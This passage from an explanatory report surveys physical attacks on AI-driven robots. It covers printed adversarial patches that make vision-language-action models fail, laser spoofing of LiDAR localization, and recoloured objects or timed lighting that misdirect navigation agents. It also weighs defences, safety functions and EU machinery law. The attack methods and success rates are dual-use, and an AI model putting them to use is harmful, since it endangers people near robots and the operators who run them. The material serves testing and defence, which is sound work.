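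The evidence from real robots is limited. Lu and colleagues report that a real arm failed every time with their patch in view, but they ran only a few trials on three tasks and don't report how often the arm succeeded without the patch. *One Patch, Many Policies* reports that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but its main text gives no numbers for this.

Liu, Lin and colleagues placed their patch, a square 25 centimetres wide, under the object that the robot had to handle. With the patch there, the four unseen models completed between 24% and 50% of their tasks. When the researchers moved it to other parts of the table, the models completed between 50% and 91%. The computed patch was about as weak away from the object as a random pattern was underneath it.

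The patch's position also determined which object the robot failed to handle. In tasks with two objects, the researchers put the patch under the second one, and the robot completed only 7 to 10 of 300 attempts. In 87% to 90% of the failures, it had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker could use this to spoil one step of a job. However, the researchers did not repeat the test with a random pattern. The two-object tasks all came from the group with the longest tasks, where a random pattern under the first object had already lowered π0's success from 85% to 44%. Some of the selective effect may therefore come from having any unfamiliar square under the object.

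### What an attacker would need in a home or factory

An attacker first needs a suitable model to compute the patch on. Anyone can download OpenVLA and π0, but a visitor can't download the model inside a Figure robot. A secret model may still contain public parts. Xu and colleagues computed patches using only the vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, and the encoded instruction. In simulation, the patches raised the failure rate from 25% to 100% for OpenVLA, from 3% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 15% to 46% for π0.

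In each case, the experiment used the encoder from the model under attack. It doesn't show how well a patch would work if a manufacturer trained a published encoder further, leaving the attacker with only an older version.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest what may happen after a model update, because OpenVLA-OFT is essentially OpenVLA with improved training. Taowen Wang's most effective patch had lowered OpenVLA's success rate to zero, but the two variants of OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 41% and 61% of the time against it. Lu and colleagues' own patch was more effective against both variants. An update can therefore weaken an old patch considerably without making it harmless, so a manufacturer that treats an update as a fix should test the old patches on the new model.

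People would see these patches. They are brightly coloured squares, and a 25-centimetre one is wider than a sheet of A4 paper. In a kitchen, one might pass for a place mat. On a factory workbench that looks the same every day, a worker would probably notice it, and would certainly find it when picking up the part on top, but might not recognise it as an attack. Some of Taowen Wang's patches look rather like the joints of a robot arm, and a person could easily mistake one for abstract art.

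The camera's position matters just as much. In Taowen Wang's simulation, the software pasted the patch into the same part of every image, so the arm could never cover it and it never appeared at an angle. Xu and colleagues pasted separate patches into the images from two cameras, which a single printed sheet can't reproduce. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, the patch lies in the simulated scene, where perspective changes its shape and other objects can hide it, so the paper's results are better evidence of how a patch would work on a real table.

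A second camera on the robot's wrist may help it resist patches. In Xu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which both had one, resisted the patches better than OpenVLA, which used a single camera. But the models differ in other ways too, so the extra camera may not be the reason. The researchers suspect that OpenVLA relies too much on the arm's appearance because an arm is in nearly every picture it was trained on.

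Lighting has received less attention. The simulated changes in Taowen Wang's and Lu's studies are geometric, such as rotation and skew, while Liu, Lin and colleagues also varied brightness and contrast. Neither Taowen Wang nor Xiaofei Wang reports separate real-robot results for different lighting. Glare from a kitchen lamp could hide part of the pattern on a glossy print, and a test under constant lighting would miss this.

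Time is another obstacle. Computing a patch from the first 30 frames took Xiaofei Wang's team about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The attacker then has to print the patch and put it in place, and the robot may have finished its job by then. The method is therefore better suited to attacking a robot that repeats the same job from the same starting position, as many factory robots do, than a household robot that clears a different table every evening.

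### What happened when researchers attacked products

Cars provide a useful comparison. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), by Ningfei Wang and colleagues, tested published patch attacks on the sign recognition in cars on the market. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but they generally did not work on the other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than the original papers had suggested.

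The researchers identified a likely reason, which they call spatial memorization. Once a commercial system recognises a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to fool the camera throughout the approach, because a single correct recognition defeats the attack.

Suppose a patch hides a sign in 90% of frames, and the sign is in view for 20 frames. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden in all of them only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The car's memory helps an attacker who wants it to detect a sign that isn't there, because one detection is enough. A false sign that the car recognises in only 10% of frames would be recognised at least once in 88% of approaches. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the difference between the two attacks would remain.

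A robot with a semantic map has a similar memory. Hiding a cup from it would be hard, because one clear view puts the cup in the map. Adding a false object is easier. In the sticker experiment, a single wrong entry sent the robot back to a piece of paper. A VLA that chooses each movement mainly from the current image lacks this protection against attacks that hide objects.

The car study is also a reason not to apply laboratory rates directly to products. OpenVLA's 100% failure rate in a simulator is a good reason to test a commercial robot, but a poor estimate of how often that robot would fail. The low overall rate for cars doesn't show that robots are safe either. Traffic signs have a standard shape and colour and stand beside a road, whereas robots handle objects that vary far more, often with the patch only centimetres away.

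### Objects that are hard to hold

An attacker can also change the object itself. A gripper with two flat jaws holds an object by friction on two opposite surfaces. If those surfaces tilt too far from perpendicular to the direction in which the jaws press, the object slips out. For a simple contact, the limit is arctan μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. This is about 27 degrees for μ = 0.5 and about 11 degrees for a greasy surface with μ = 0.2. A small change in shape can therefore turn a secure grasp into a bad one while the object looks almost the same.

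*Adversarial Grasp Objects*, a 2019 paper from a robotics group in California, describes programs that search for shapes that are hard for robots to grasp. The group also tested 3D-printed examples, which were harder to grasp. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which changes to images or shapes made robots' grasps less stable.

Few people could use the method, because the attacker has to manufacture an object and get it among the things the robot handles. A supplier could do this more easily than a visitor to the home. Someone who only wants the robot to drop a cup can put a little cooking oil on the cup. Updating the vision model would not change the friction, although a better grasp planner might find another place to hold the object. Touch sensors are more useful because they can detect the slip, whether it comes from a computed shape, oil or a worn edge.

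### Defences, and attackers who know about them

The simplest defence is to filter the camera image to try to destroy the pattern. Retraining the model to cope with patches takes more work but gives better results. A fair test has to let the attacker compute a new patch against the defended model, because otherwise it may show only that the old patch no longer works.

The failure rates below are for OpenVLA in LIBERO.

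| Defence | No patch, with defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, with defence | New patch against the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image compression (Xiaofei Wang and colleagues) | Not reported | 81.0% | 79.2% | Not reported |
| Blurring (Xiaofei Wang and colleagues) | Not reported | 81.0% | 80.2% | Not reported |
| Retrained vision encoder (Xu and colleagues) | 26.8% | 100% | 65.8% | Not reported |
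| Protected attention (Yin and Zhang) | 23.3% | 100% | 25.9% | Yes |

Filtering the images did almost nothing to stop the patches, because a patch that works from several angles consists partly of large shapes that remain visible after blurring or compression.

Xu and colleagues retrained the vision encoder to produce nearly the same numbers for an image with or without a patch. This lowered success on ordinary tasks by only about 1.5 percentage points. It reduced failures caused by two types of Taowen Wang's patches by 19 and 36 points, but the robot still failed two tasks in three, which is too many for it to be useful.

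Yin and Zhang (2026) argue in *VLAGuard* that this kind of training protects the wrong thing. Their patch draws the VLA's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, away from the gripper and the object. A robot with Xu and colleagues' defence failed 96.6% of the time against this patch.

Their own defence uses two copies of the model. One is given clean images, and the other is given the same images with a patch added. Training adjusts the second copy's vision encoder until its attention goes to the same places as the first copy's and moves in the same way over time. The robot then runs only the second copy, so the defence adds no delay.

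In a real-robot test with five tasks, including opening a drawer and pouring a liquid, the defence raised the success rate under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, far more than in the other real-robot experiments described here. The robot still failed about a third of the time, although some of those failures would have happened without a patch.

The simulated result may overstate how well the defence works. Yin and Zhang gave the attacker access to the defended model, but the new patch raised the failure rate to only 25.9%, compared with 24.1% for a random pattern. Either the defence removes nearly all of the weakness, or the program searching for a new patch got stuck before finding a stronger one. The new patch was also made with the method that the defence was trained to resist. An attacker with a different goal, such as making the arm's movements as wrong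 as possible, might do better with the same access.

*VLAGuard* also seems to contain a copying error in its comparison with older attacks. Several failure rates it lists for Xu and colleagues' defence match that team's published figures to the decimal, but appear under different attacks. For example, 43.9% and 86.7% belong to one of Taowen Wang's patches in the original paper and to another in *VLAGuard*. This doesn't directly affect the results for the new defence, but another group should repeat the comparison before a manufacturer relies on it.

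Some patches resemble the joints of a robot arm, so Taowen Wang and colleagues suggest that the software could work out where the real joints are and ignore anything that looks like a joint elsewhere. The joint sensors already supply the measurements this needs, and a printed patch can't change them. Wang and colleagues did not test the idea, and it would not help against patches like Lu and colleagues', which don't imitate an arm.

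## How can a robot be made to lose its position or choose the wrong route?

A robot can end up in the wrong room for two reasons. Its software may have recorded the wrong position, so that it plans a sensible route from the wrong starting point. Or the position may be right, but the robot misreads the scene or the instruction and heads the wrong way. A tester can tell these failures apart by measuring the robot's actual position and checking whether it differs from the position in the log, which would mean the robot was lost.

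A robot can lose its position when shelves are rearranged, when aisles look identical, or when a worker carries it to another corridor. Researchers have also caused this by using lasers on real sensors. Attacks that make a robot choose the wrong route often work too, but the experiments described here tested them only in simulation.

### Fitting a scan to a map

Most mobile robots find their position by scan matching, in which the software slides the current distance readings over the map until they fit. Suppose a robot drives along a straight wall with one alcove. The map gives the distance to the wall, in metres, at ten points along the way:

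2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2

The robot measures three neighbouring points and gets 2, 3, 2. The software compares these readings with the map at each of the eight possible positions and adds up the differences. The total is zero only around the alcove, so the position is clear. Farther along, the robot measures 2, 2, 2, which matches the map exactly at five positions.

If someone fills the alcove with a crate, the robot also measures 2, 2, 2 in front of the crate. The total difference is then 1 at the robot's true position and 0 at five wrong ones, so all five wrong positions fit the measurements better than the true one.

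A real robot has to find its heading as well as its position, but it takes hundreds of readings in many directions. Its wheel sensors also measure roughly how far it has moved since the last scan, so it can rule out a position six metres away. One crate should therefore rarely make it lose its way. The risk is greater in places like a long, plain corridor, where few readings can correct the drift of the wheel sensors.

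Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, use a standard way to calculate this weakness. For each reading i, let eᵢ be the distance between the measured point and the nearest point on the map, and let Jᵢ describe how eᵢ changes when the estimated position shifts. The software adds up

H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix H measures how well the readings determine the robot's position in the direction they constrain least. Suppose 100 readings hit the side walls of a corridor and 5 hit the end wall. If we ignore the heading, H contains 100 for movement across the corridor and 5 for movement along it. If the end wall is out of range, the 5 becomes 0, and the software could shift its estimate of the robot's position along the corridor without making the fit worse.

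Many robots estimate their position with a method called Monte Carlo localization. The software keeps a large set of guesses about the robot's position and heading, works out what the sensors should measure at each, and drops the guesses that poorly match the actual readings. In a warehouse with identical aisles, guesses in several aisles can remain for a long time, and the software may drop the correct ones by chance.

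### Moved shelves, hidden markers and darkness

Factory vehicles usually filter moving objects out of their laser readings and compare the rest with a fixed map, as Jubro Kool and Lillskog (2019) explain in *Localizing in semi-static & cluttered environments with map updates*. The filter can remove a passing forklift but not a shelf that someone moved last night, because the shelf is now standing still and looks like part of the building.

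Omron's *Mobile Robot Software Suite User's Guide* (2017) warns of similar problems. In a warehouse where goods often move, the robot's readings may not match its map closely enough. Among many high racks, its confidence score may fall below 20%, and it then becomes lost. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2020) calls for enough distinctive, permanent landmarks and advises installers to erase carts and boxes from a new map. Erasing them keeps the robot from relying on them to work out its position.

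A robot can also fail without getting lost. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), researchers mapped a room for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, before bringing in the tables for the experiment. Nobody was trying to mislead Spot, but it often dropped the object just outside its container, which was its most frequent failure. The researchers suspected that the new tables led to small position errors that added up during the task, and that the container itself might have been placed inaccurately, which they considered the worse problem.

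Floor and wall markers give a robot a more exact position at a few important places. The MiR250 uses its laser scanners to find a specially shaped plate at a charging station or pallet rack, then lines itself up with it. Hiding the plate would probably stop the robot from docking, but the robot could still navigate the rest of the building. The effect of covering a floor marker depends on the sensor. A sheet of cardboard would hide a printed code from a camera but would hardly weaken the field of a magnetic tape.

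LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it. Omron's alternative for warehouses is a camera that uses the ceiling lights as landmarks, so anyone who can reach the light switch can disable it. Pallets can't easily block the camera's view, and a few dead bulbs don't matter.

Other factories track their robots with ceiling cameras. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes onboard SLAM as an essential fallback in case something blocks those cameras. In homes, a robot vacuum that navigates with an ordinary camera needs light, but one with LiDAR can navigate in the dark.

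### How often robots fail to find their position

None of the experiments described here used a robot vacuum, but two measured how well other machines determine their position in difficult surroundings. *ShelfAware* (Agrawal, Brawer and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in a mock shop with repetitive aisles. The method uses both the shape of the surroundings and the kinds of products on the shelves, and it found the correct position in 97% of trials. In a working grocery store, it clearly outperformed methods that used only the shape.

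The task was probably harder than it would be for a factory AMR, because the tests used a depth camera with a reliable range of six metres, mounted on a cart or worn on a person's chest, and no LiDAR or wheel sensors. Keeping track of the position afterwards was also difficult, and even the new method, the best of those tested, did so in only 66% of trials.

ShelfAware compares the proportions of different products in view rather than looking for particular items in fixed places, so it can tolerate ordinary restocking. It might be less reliable if someone swapped the contents of two aisles, because the proportions would then match the wrong aisle.

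Another test resembles what Beane's hospital workers did when they moved robots off their routes. In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026), researchers picked up a robot and put it down at ten places in each of three indoor environments, with people standing nearby and some furniture moved where possible. The standard software, a widely used free package, settled on a position in 7 of 10 cases in one environment, 2 of 10 in another and none in the third. When it succeeded, it took about a minute on average. The researchers' own method took less than a second in all ten cases in the first environment.

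The researchers told the standard software to search the whole map as soon as they had put the robot down. A worker who hides a robot in the basement won't start that search, so the software would first have to detect that something was wrong. Moving a robot takes no technical knowledge, although a MiR250 is much harder to carry than a small research robot.

### Lasers aimed at the LiDAR

A laser can make a LiDAR record surfaces that aren't there, or miss surfaces that are. Nagata and colleagues used one against a ground vehicle outdoors and measured how far its estimated path deviated from the correct one. They tested three localization programs:

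| Program | Error when the laser removed points | Error when the laser added false points |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's summary gives errors of more than 4.2 metres for all three programs, but this was true only when the laser removed points. Either kind of error would be serious indoors, where an aisle may be only two or three metres wide.

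The vehicle relied on LiDAR alone, however, with no wheel or inertial sensors to check it against. The error also depended on the surroundings. In simulation, the average error mostly stayed below half a metre where there were useful surfaces in many directions, but ranged from 1.3 to 16.7 metres in the most vulnerable places, where these surfaces were concentrated on one side. Rooms and factory halls usually have walls or machines all around, so this attack should be weaker there.

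The same research group then designed an attack for such places, described in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026). They tested it and an older attack on recorded drives around a campus, with the interference simulated, and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached three metres. The new attack succeeded in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the older one.

The researchers also recorded data indoors with a real LiDAR and an inertial sensor while a laser interfered with the scans. They ran three localization programs 100 times on each recording, and the new attack succeeded nearly every time. These runs differed only in the programs' random starting values, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks. The researchers didn't use the estimated positions to steer a robot, so we don't know where one would have gone or whether its safety scanners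 would have stopped it.

An attacker would need optical equipment and expert knowledge, and would have to know the robot's route and the type of LiDAR it uses, but would not need access to its software. The attacker's laser also needs a clear line of sight to the sensor, and on many indoor robots the LiDAR is close to the floor, where furniture, pallets and people's legs often block the view. Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false readings much harder to insert.

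Both studies used 3D LiDARs, but many AMRs have lasers that scan only a flat plane. *SLAMSpoof* mentions an earlier attack on a laser of this kind, which did not go beyond the laboratory. Laser interference is far-fetched in a home. A well-funded competitor or a contractor could try it in a factory, but anyone allowed on the floor could cause a similar delay by putting a few pallets in the robot's way.

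### The right position but the wrong route

Even a robot that knows where it is can take the wrong route. A closed door may force it into a detour, or a printed sign may redirect it. An attacker can also change how an object looks, so that the robot drives past its destination or towards something else.

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, put computed patches on household objects that a simulated robot had to find. They had white-box access to its vision model. On average, the robot found its target in 94.9% of runs without patches and 72.5% with them. Success fell from 100% to 60% for televisions but did not change for beds, although the robot took a longer route to the bed.

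With the patch on the television, the vision model missed it in 98% of test views, compared with 19% without the patch. The robot still found the television in 60% of runs, probably because a single correct view can be enough, as with the traffic signs.

The rates for individual objects are less precise than they look. The paper describes 100 runs for each kind of object, but rates such as 93.75% and 78.57% can't come from 100 runs. Several of the rates would fit groups of only 14 to 17 runs, where a different result in one run would change the rate by six or seven points.

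Changing an object's appearance can also send a robot to the wrong place. In *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) altered the surface of a simulated chair. The vision model labelled it "chair" with a confidence of 0.44 before the change and "table" with a confidence of 0.81 after it. If the robot stores the wrong label in its semantic map, an order to go to the table can send it to the chair, even though it never loses its position.

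Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, attacked a model that follows written directions through scanned homes. They recoloured one large object on the route, such as a sofa or a cabinet. One version of the attack was meant to make the robot stop there, and another to send it to a place the attacker had chosen. The table shows results for instructions the researchers had not used to compute the colours.

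| Result | Shorter directions, normal object | Shorter directions, altered object | Longer directions, normal object | Longer directions, altered object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the object | 1.0% | 76.0% | 14.2% | 25.2% |
| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.7% | 21.6% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
| Ends at its proper destination, despite the diversion attack | 82.4% | 53.9% | 59.1% | 25.6% |

With shorter directions, the attacker could stop the robot far more often than steer it. Steering is harder because the altered object has to influence several decisions in a row, some made after the object is out of the robot's view. Even failed attempts to divert the robot often kept it from reaching its proper destination, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt its work.

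The attack requires access to the model's internals and a three-dimensional scan of the home, and few visitors could get either. The simulation also left out much of the difficulty of driving, because the robot jumped between fixed viewpoints and the researchers brought it to the altered object before letting it choose its own route.

*AdvNav* (2026) points out that most earlier attacks on robots' vision assume white-box access. *AdvNav* needs only black-box access, but it changes the camera images directly, so an attacker would have to get into the robot's software or tamper with its camera rather than rearrange the room.

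### Turning the lights up, down, on and off

Lighting is much easier to change than the colours of a sofa. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested two navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe, in simulated homes where the robot had to find an object, fetch one or visit every room. They counted only runs that had succeeded under normal lighting.

With a random but steady brightness, 12–24% of these runs failed in five of the six combinations of model and task, and 75% failed in the sixth, SPOC's fetching task. Failure rates rose to 47–100% when the researchers searched for the most disruptive steady brightness, and to 53–100% when they added well-timed switching.

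These figures probably overstate the effect of the light. In the paper's equations, the model draws each action from a probability distribution, so a robot that succeeds once may fail the next time under the same light. The search also stops as soon as the robot fails at any brightness. If every run had a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the light, ten tries would produce at least one failure 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A good control would have repeated the runs just as often without changing the light.

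The effect of timing is better evidence that light matters. In FLaRe's fetching task, 94% of runs failed when the software chose when to switch the light, compared with 74% when it switched the light equally often at random times. The difference was much smaller in most other combinations.

The attacker has to know the robot's position and heading, and predict its next movement with the light on and off, to time the switches, so a child playing with the switch couldn't do it. The attack worked best with unlimited switching, which anyone in the room would notice. Most real cameras adjust their exposure automatically, so a modest change in brightness may have less effect than it did in simulation. A tester can still easily try a dim room, a bright room and a light that goes out halfway through the task.

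### How a lost robot recovers

If a robot's scans no longer fit the map, it can still estimate its movement using wheel odometry, which counts the turns of the wheels, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Neither senses the room, so moved furniture, darkness and false laser readings don't affect them. But their errors accumulate. A heading error of two degrees puts a robot about 1.7 metres out of line after fifty metres, so it can rely on these sensors alone only for a short time.

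They can also reveal that the LiDAR position is wrong. In the defence that Nagata and colleagues propose, the software calculates how far the two kinds of estimate differ in direction and in speed:

D = w₁ × E(direction) + w₂ × E(speed)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each difference counts. If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position and uses the inertial and wheel sensors instead. When the interference ends, the software restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

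In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the software detected 97% of the errors caused by the attack. It also kept the position error from growing sharply. The researchers did not test the defence on a real robot, and they note that the best weights are hard to choose if the route isn't known in advance. An attacker who shifted the position slowly might stay below the threshold, and even at two centimetres per second, the error would exceed a metre within a minute.

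Such a check can detect a contradiction but can't always identify which sensor is wrong. If someone carries the robot to another corridor, its wheels don't turn, so the wheel sensors indicate that it hasn't moved. The LiDAR shows the new surroundings correctly. Software that always rejects the LiDAR data when the sensors disagree would keep the old, false position. It would be safer for the robot to stop and search the whole map for its position again.

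A low confidence score is another useful warning, but a high one can be misleading. In the alcove example, the readings fitted perfectly at five wrong places, so a score that measures only how well the scan fits would be highest there. The software should therefore also compare the best fit with the second best, and treat the position as uncertain if the two are about equally good but far apart. Driving slowly forward may then bring a distinctive landmark into range and let the robot determine its position.

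If a robot can't recover its position on its own, it can stop and call for help. According to Quasi's *What to Do If the Model C2 Loses Localization*, the delivery robot's touchscreen displays an error message and prompts for the nearest waypoint. A person then moves the robot there, and it finds its position again. Quasi recommends moving it to a spot near distinctive landmarks from the original map.

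If the threshold for stopping is strict, a saboteur can halt the robot just by slightly rearranging the room. A more lenient threshold lets the robot continue with a larger position error. The right setting depends on what the robot does. A vacuum that is half a metre off course misses some dust, while a robot carrying a heavy load past a staircase should stop much sooner.

None of these checks helps a robot that knows its position but has chosen the wrong route. If the robot has a map with named rooms, its software can compare its movements with the order and raise an alarm when, for example, a robot sent to the kitchen keeps moving away from the kitchen. A VLA that navigates only by camera images has no such map, so this check isn't possible.

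## Do safety sensors, force limits and product law already cover hostile surroundings?

Safety sensors, force limits and product law cover hostile surroundings only in part. A robot's safety functions mainly keep it from hitting or crushing people, and they work the same way whether an accident or an attacker created the danger. They don't stop it from delivering the wrong part, pulling a book out from under a vase or handing someone a knife. European law covers more ways of getting hurt, but no provision in force in December 2026 deals specifically with an object that someone has placed to mislead a robot.

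### Safety-rated functions and learned models

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function, roughly, as one that reduces a risk and whose failure can increase that risk. Engineers call such a function safety-rated once they have shown that it fails dangerously less often than a set limit. A commonly used scale, in the standard ISO 13849-1, runs from performance level a to e. Level d, which manufacturers often use for protective stops, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation.

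Nobody can give a comparable figure for a VLA, because no one has a complete list of the model's possible errors from which to calculate how often a dangerous one would occur, as opposed to a harmless one such as leaving a bed unmade. Engineers therefore usually let the learned model propose a movement and have a much simpler controller, with its own sensors, that can halt it. A printed patch that misleads the camera doesn't change what a separate laser scanner measures.

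The rating mostly concerns faults in the equipment, such as a broken wire or a frozen processor. A scanner can miss a clean pane of glass without having a fault, so a robot can hit the glass while its safety system works as certified.

### Stopping, keeping a distance and limiting force

The simplest protection is the protective stop, such as the one the MiR250's laser scanners trigger. Mobile robots usually enlarge the guarded zone as they speed up, because they need more room to brake.

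Speed and separation monitoring is more gradual. The robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the gap becomes too small. In simplified form, the smallest safe distance is

S = vₕ × (tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣ × tᵣ + B + C

- vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot. Engineers usually assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.
- tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop.
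- vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person.
- B is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is a margin for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches into the zone before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes evenly to a stop over 0.2 metres in 0.4 seconds. With a margin of 0.2 metres, S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

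The calculation depends on the floor's grip. If spilled oil doubles a mobile robot's braking time, its braking distance also doubles and S rises to 2.14 metres. A robot that still keeps only 1.3 metres away may then hit someone, even though its scanner detected the person in time. This is one of the few ways in which a change to the surroundings can weaken the safety layer itself, and it can happen as easily through an accident, such as a leaking pallet, as through sabotage.

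Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but keeps the contact gentle enough not to injure them. The arm is light, padded or slow, or it stops when its joint sensors detect resistance. The permitted force depends on which part of the body the robot touches. These rules were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, and are now part of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report.

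| Result of an attack | Protective stop | Speed and separation monitoring | Power and force limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves towards a person | Usually prevents contact | Usually prevents contact | Softens the contact |
| Robot drives into clean glass | Fails if the scanner misses the glass | Fails for the same reason | May soften the impact |
| Robot delivers the wrong part | No effect | No effect | No effect |
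| Vase or load falls | Helps only if a person is already in the zone | Helps only if a person is already close | No effect on the fall |
| Robot hands over a knife, hot pan or cleaning fluid | No effect if handovers are allowed | No effect if handovers are allowed | Limits the push, but not burns or poisoning |
| Someone blocks the robot | Carries out the attacker's aim | Carries out the attacker's aim | May stop the arm on contact |

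A safe force limit depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, produces a pressure of 0.1 newtons per square millimetre if it spreads over five square centimetres of padding. If the same push goes through one square millimetre of blade, the pressure on the skin is 500 times as high. In a factory, an engineer can check each tool and part in advance, but a household robot that fetches whatever its owner names may pick up something nobody checked, as the simulated robot did when it took a knife in front of a misleading sticker.

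### Safety makes a robot easy to stop

Making the scanner less sensitive would make it harder to stop a robot with a cardboard box, but it would also increase the risk to people's legs. Most manufacturers would rightly reject that change.

The Machinery Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stop, provided this creates no danger. A vehicle stopped by a box then loses only the time the box was there, but it may lose much more if it has to wait for an employee. The rules for emergency stops are stricter. With few exceptions, a machine must have an emergency stop that is clearly visible and quick to reach, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Anyone who can reach the button can therefore halt the robot until someone deliberately restarts it.

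Stopping a humanoid can itself be dangerous, because it may fall. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced, and notes that they could become unstable without power. Assuming its centre of mass is halfway up, at 84 centimetres, the 30-kilogram NEO would release about 250 joules if it toppled over, roughly 15 times the energy of the heaviest object falling from the highest support in the EnvTrap benchmark. A humanoid therefore needs a controlled way to crouch or sit down, and testers should trigger the stop while it is walking or carrying something.

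### Factories have someone to check the room

A factory can put a fence around an arm, mark lanes for vehicles and train everyone who works near them. ISO 10218-1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), and ISO 10218-2 covers its integration into a workplace. The installer therefore has to assess the finished installation, including the tool, the parts and the surroundings.

Nobody inspects a home before a robot starts working there, so the manufacturer has to anticipate toddlers, pets, stairs and hot pans in homes it has never seen. The European Union tells manufacturers, in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, to take account of consumers' lack of knowledge and experience. Keeping the robot at a distance from people is also less practical in a home. A robot that halted whenever someone came within 1.3 metres could hardly work in a small kitchen or hand anyone a cup,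 so household robots with arms have to rely more on limiting force.

The safety standards divide robots up by type and by workplace:

| Standard | Robots covered | Status | Main limit of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their integration | Published in 2025 | Risks from moving around the site |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published | Excludes self-balancing robots |
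| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition; replacement in final approval in mid-2026 | Does not cover industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots, including humanoids | Committee draft in mid-2026 | Excludes homes and public places |

The last of these is meant to fill a gap that BSI, the British standards body, pointed out: no ISO safety standard covered self-balancing robots in industry. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it should be ready around mid-2028. BMW is therefore using humanoids before the standard for them is finished. ISO has also prepared a working draft for other industrial mobile robots that don't count as trucks.

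ISO 13482 is the standard that comes closest to covering a humanoid in a home. ISO says its new edition considers physical contact between people and service robots. But IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stands stably by itself, so a manufacturer can't simply apply the rules for a wheeled robot to a humanoid that might fall on a child.

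The new ISO 10218 also contains cybersecurity requirements, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. These concern security that affects the robot's safety, which is a separate issue from whether a false label causes a vision model to give the wrong output.

### Tampering with the machine or with the room?

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Until then, manufacturers can sell robots under the old rules. The new regulation's section on "protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device not create a hazardous situation, and that manufacturers protect safety-critical software, data and the hardware that gives access to them. Despite the section's title, these requirements do not mention objects that mislead a robot.

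CENELEC's *prEN 50742* (2026), a draft standard from the European electrotechnical standards body, defines corruption as "accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data" that could lead to a hazardous situation. A sticker with a false name on a bottle doesn't modify data directly, but it arguably does so indirectly, because the robot may store that name in its semantic map. The draft also counts an optical link as a connection if it can exchange information, and a camera that reads written orders is fairly similar to such a link.

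This argument probably reads too much into the draft. The draft excludes normal operational changes, such as the signal from opening a safety gate, from the interventions it covers, and a robot that sees a label and writes the name in its map is also operating normally. The draft's examples of threat analysis also count against the argument. They are a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. The standard was in its final vote in October 2026.

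A different section of the Regulation is more likely to cover hostile surroundings. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, intended and unintended external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The wording does not limit these attempts to ones made through a cable or a network. If someone puts up a sign that makes a factory vehicle drive at people, the sign is an external influence and the attempt is malicious.

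The recital on malicious third parties weakens this reading because it introduces them among the risks of new digital technologies. The draft standard also treats the provision as part of protection against corruption, and the European Commission's experts cover the two subjects in one guidance chapter, endorsed on November 5, 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes that chapter as dealing with cybersecurity. The guidance isn't legally binding, and its parts on autonomous mobile machines and AI safety functions were still unfinished in November. The provision's wording alone seems to cover a dangerous misleading object, but a manufacturer could reasonably argue otherwise until a court or the Commission settles the question.

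### The accident is covered even if the attack isn't

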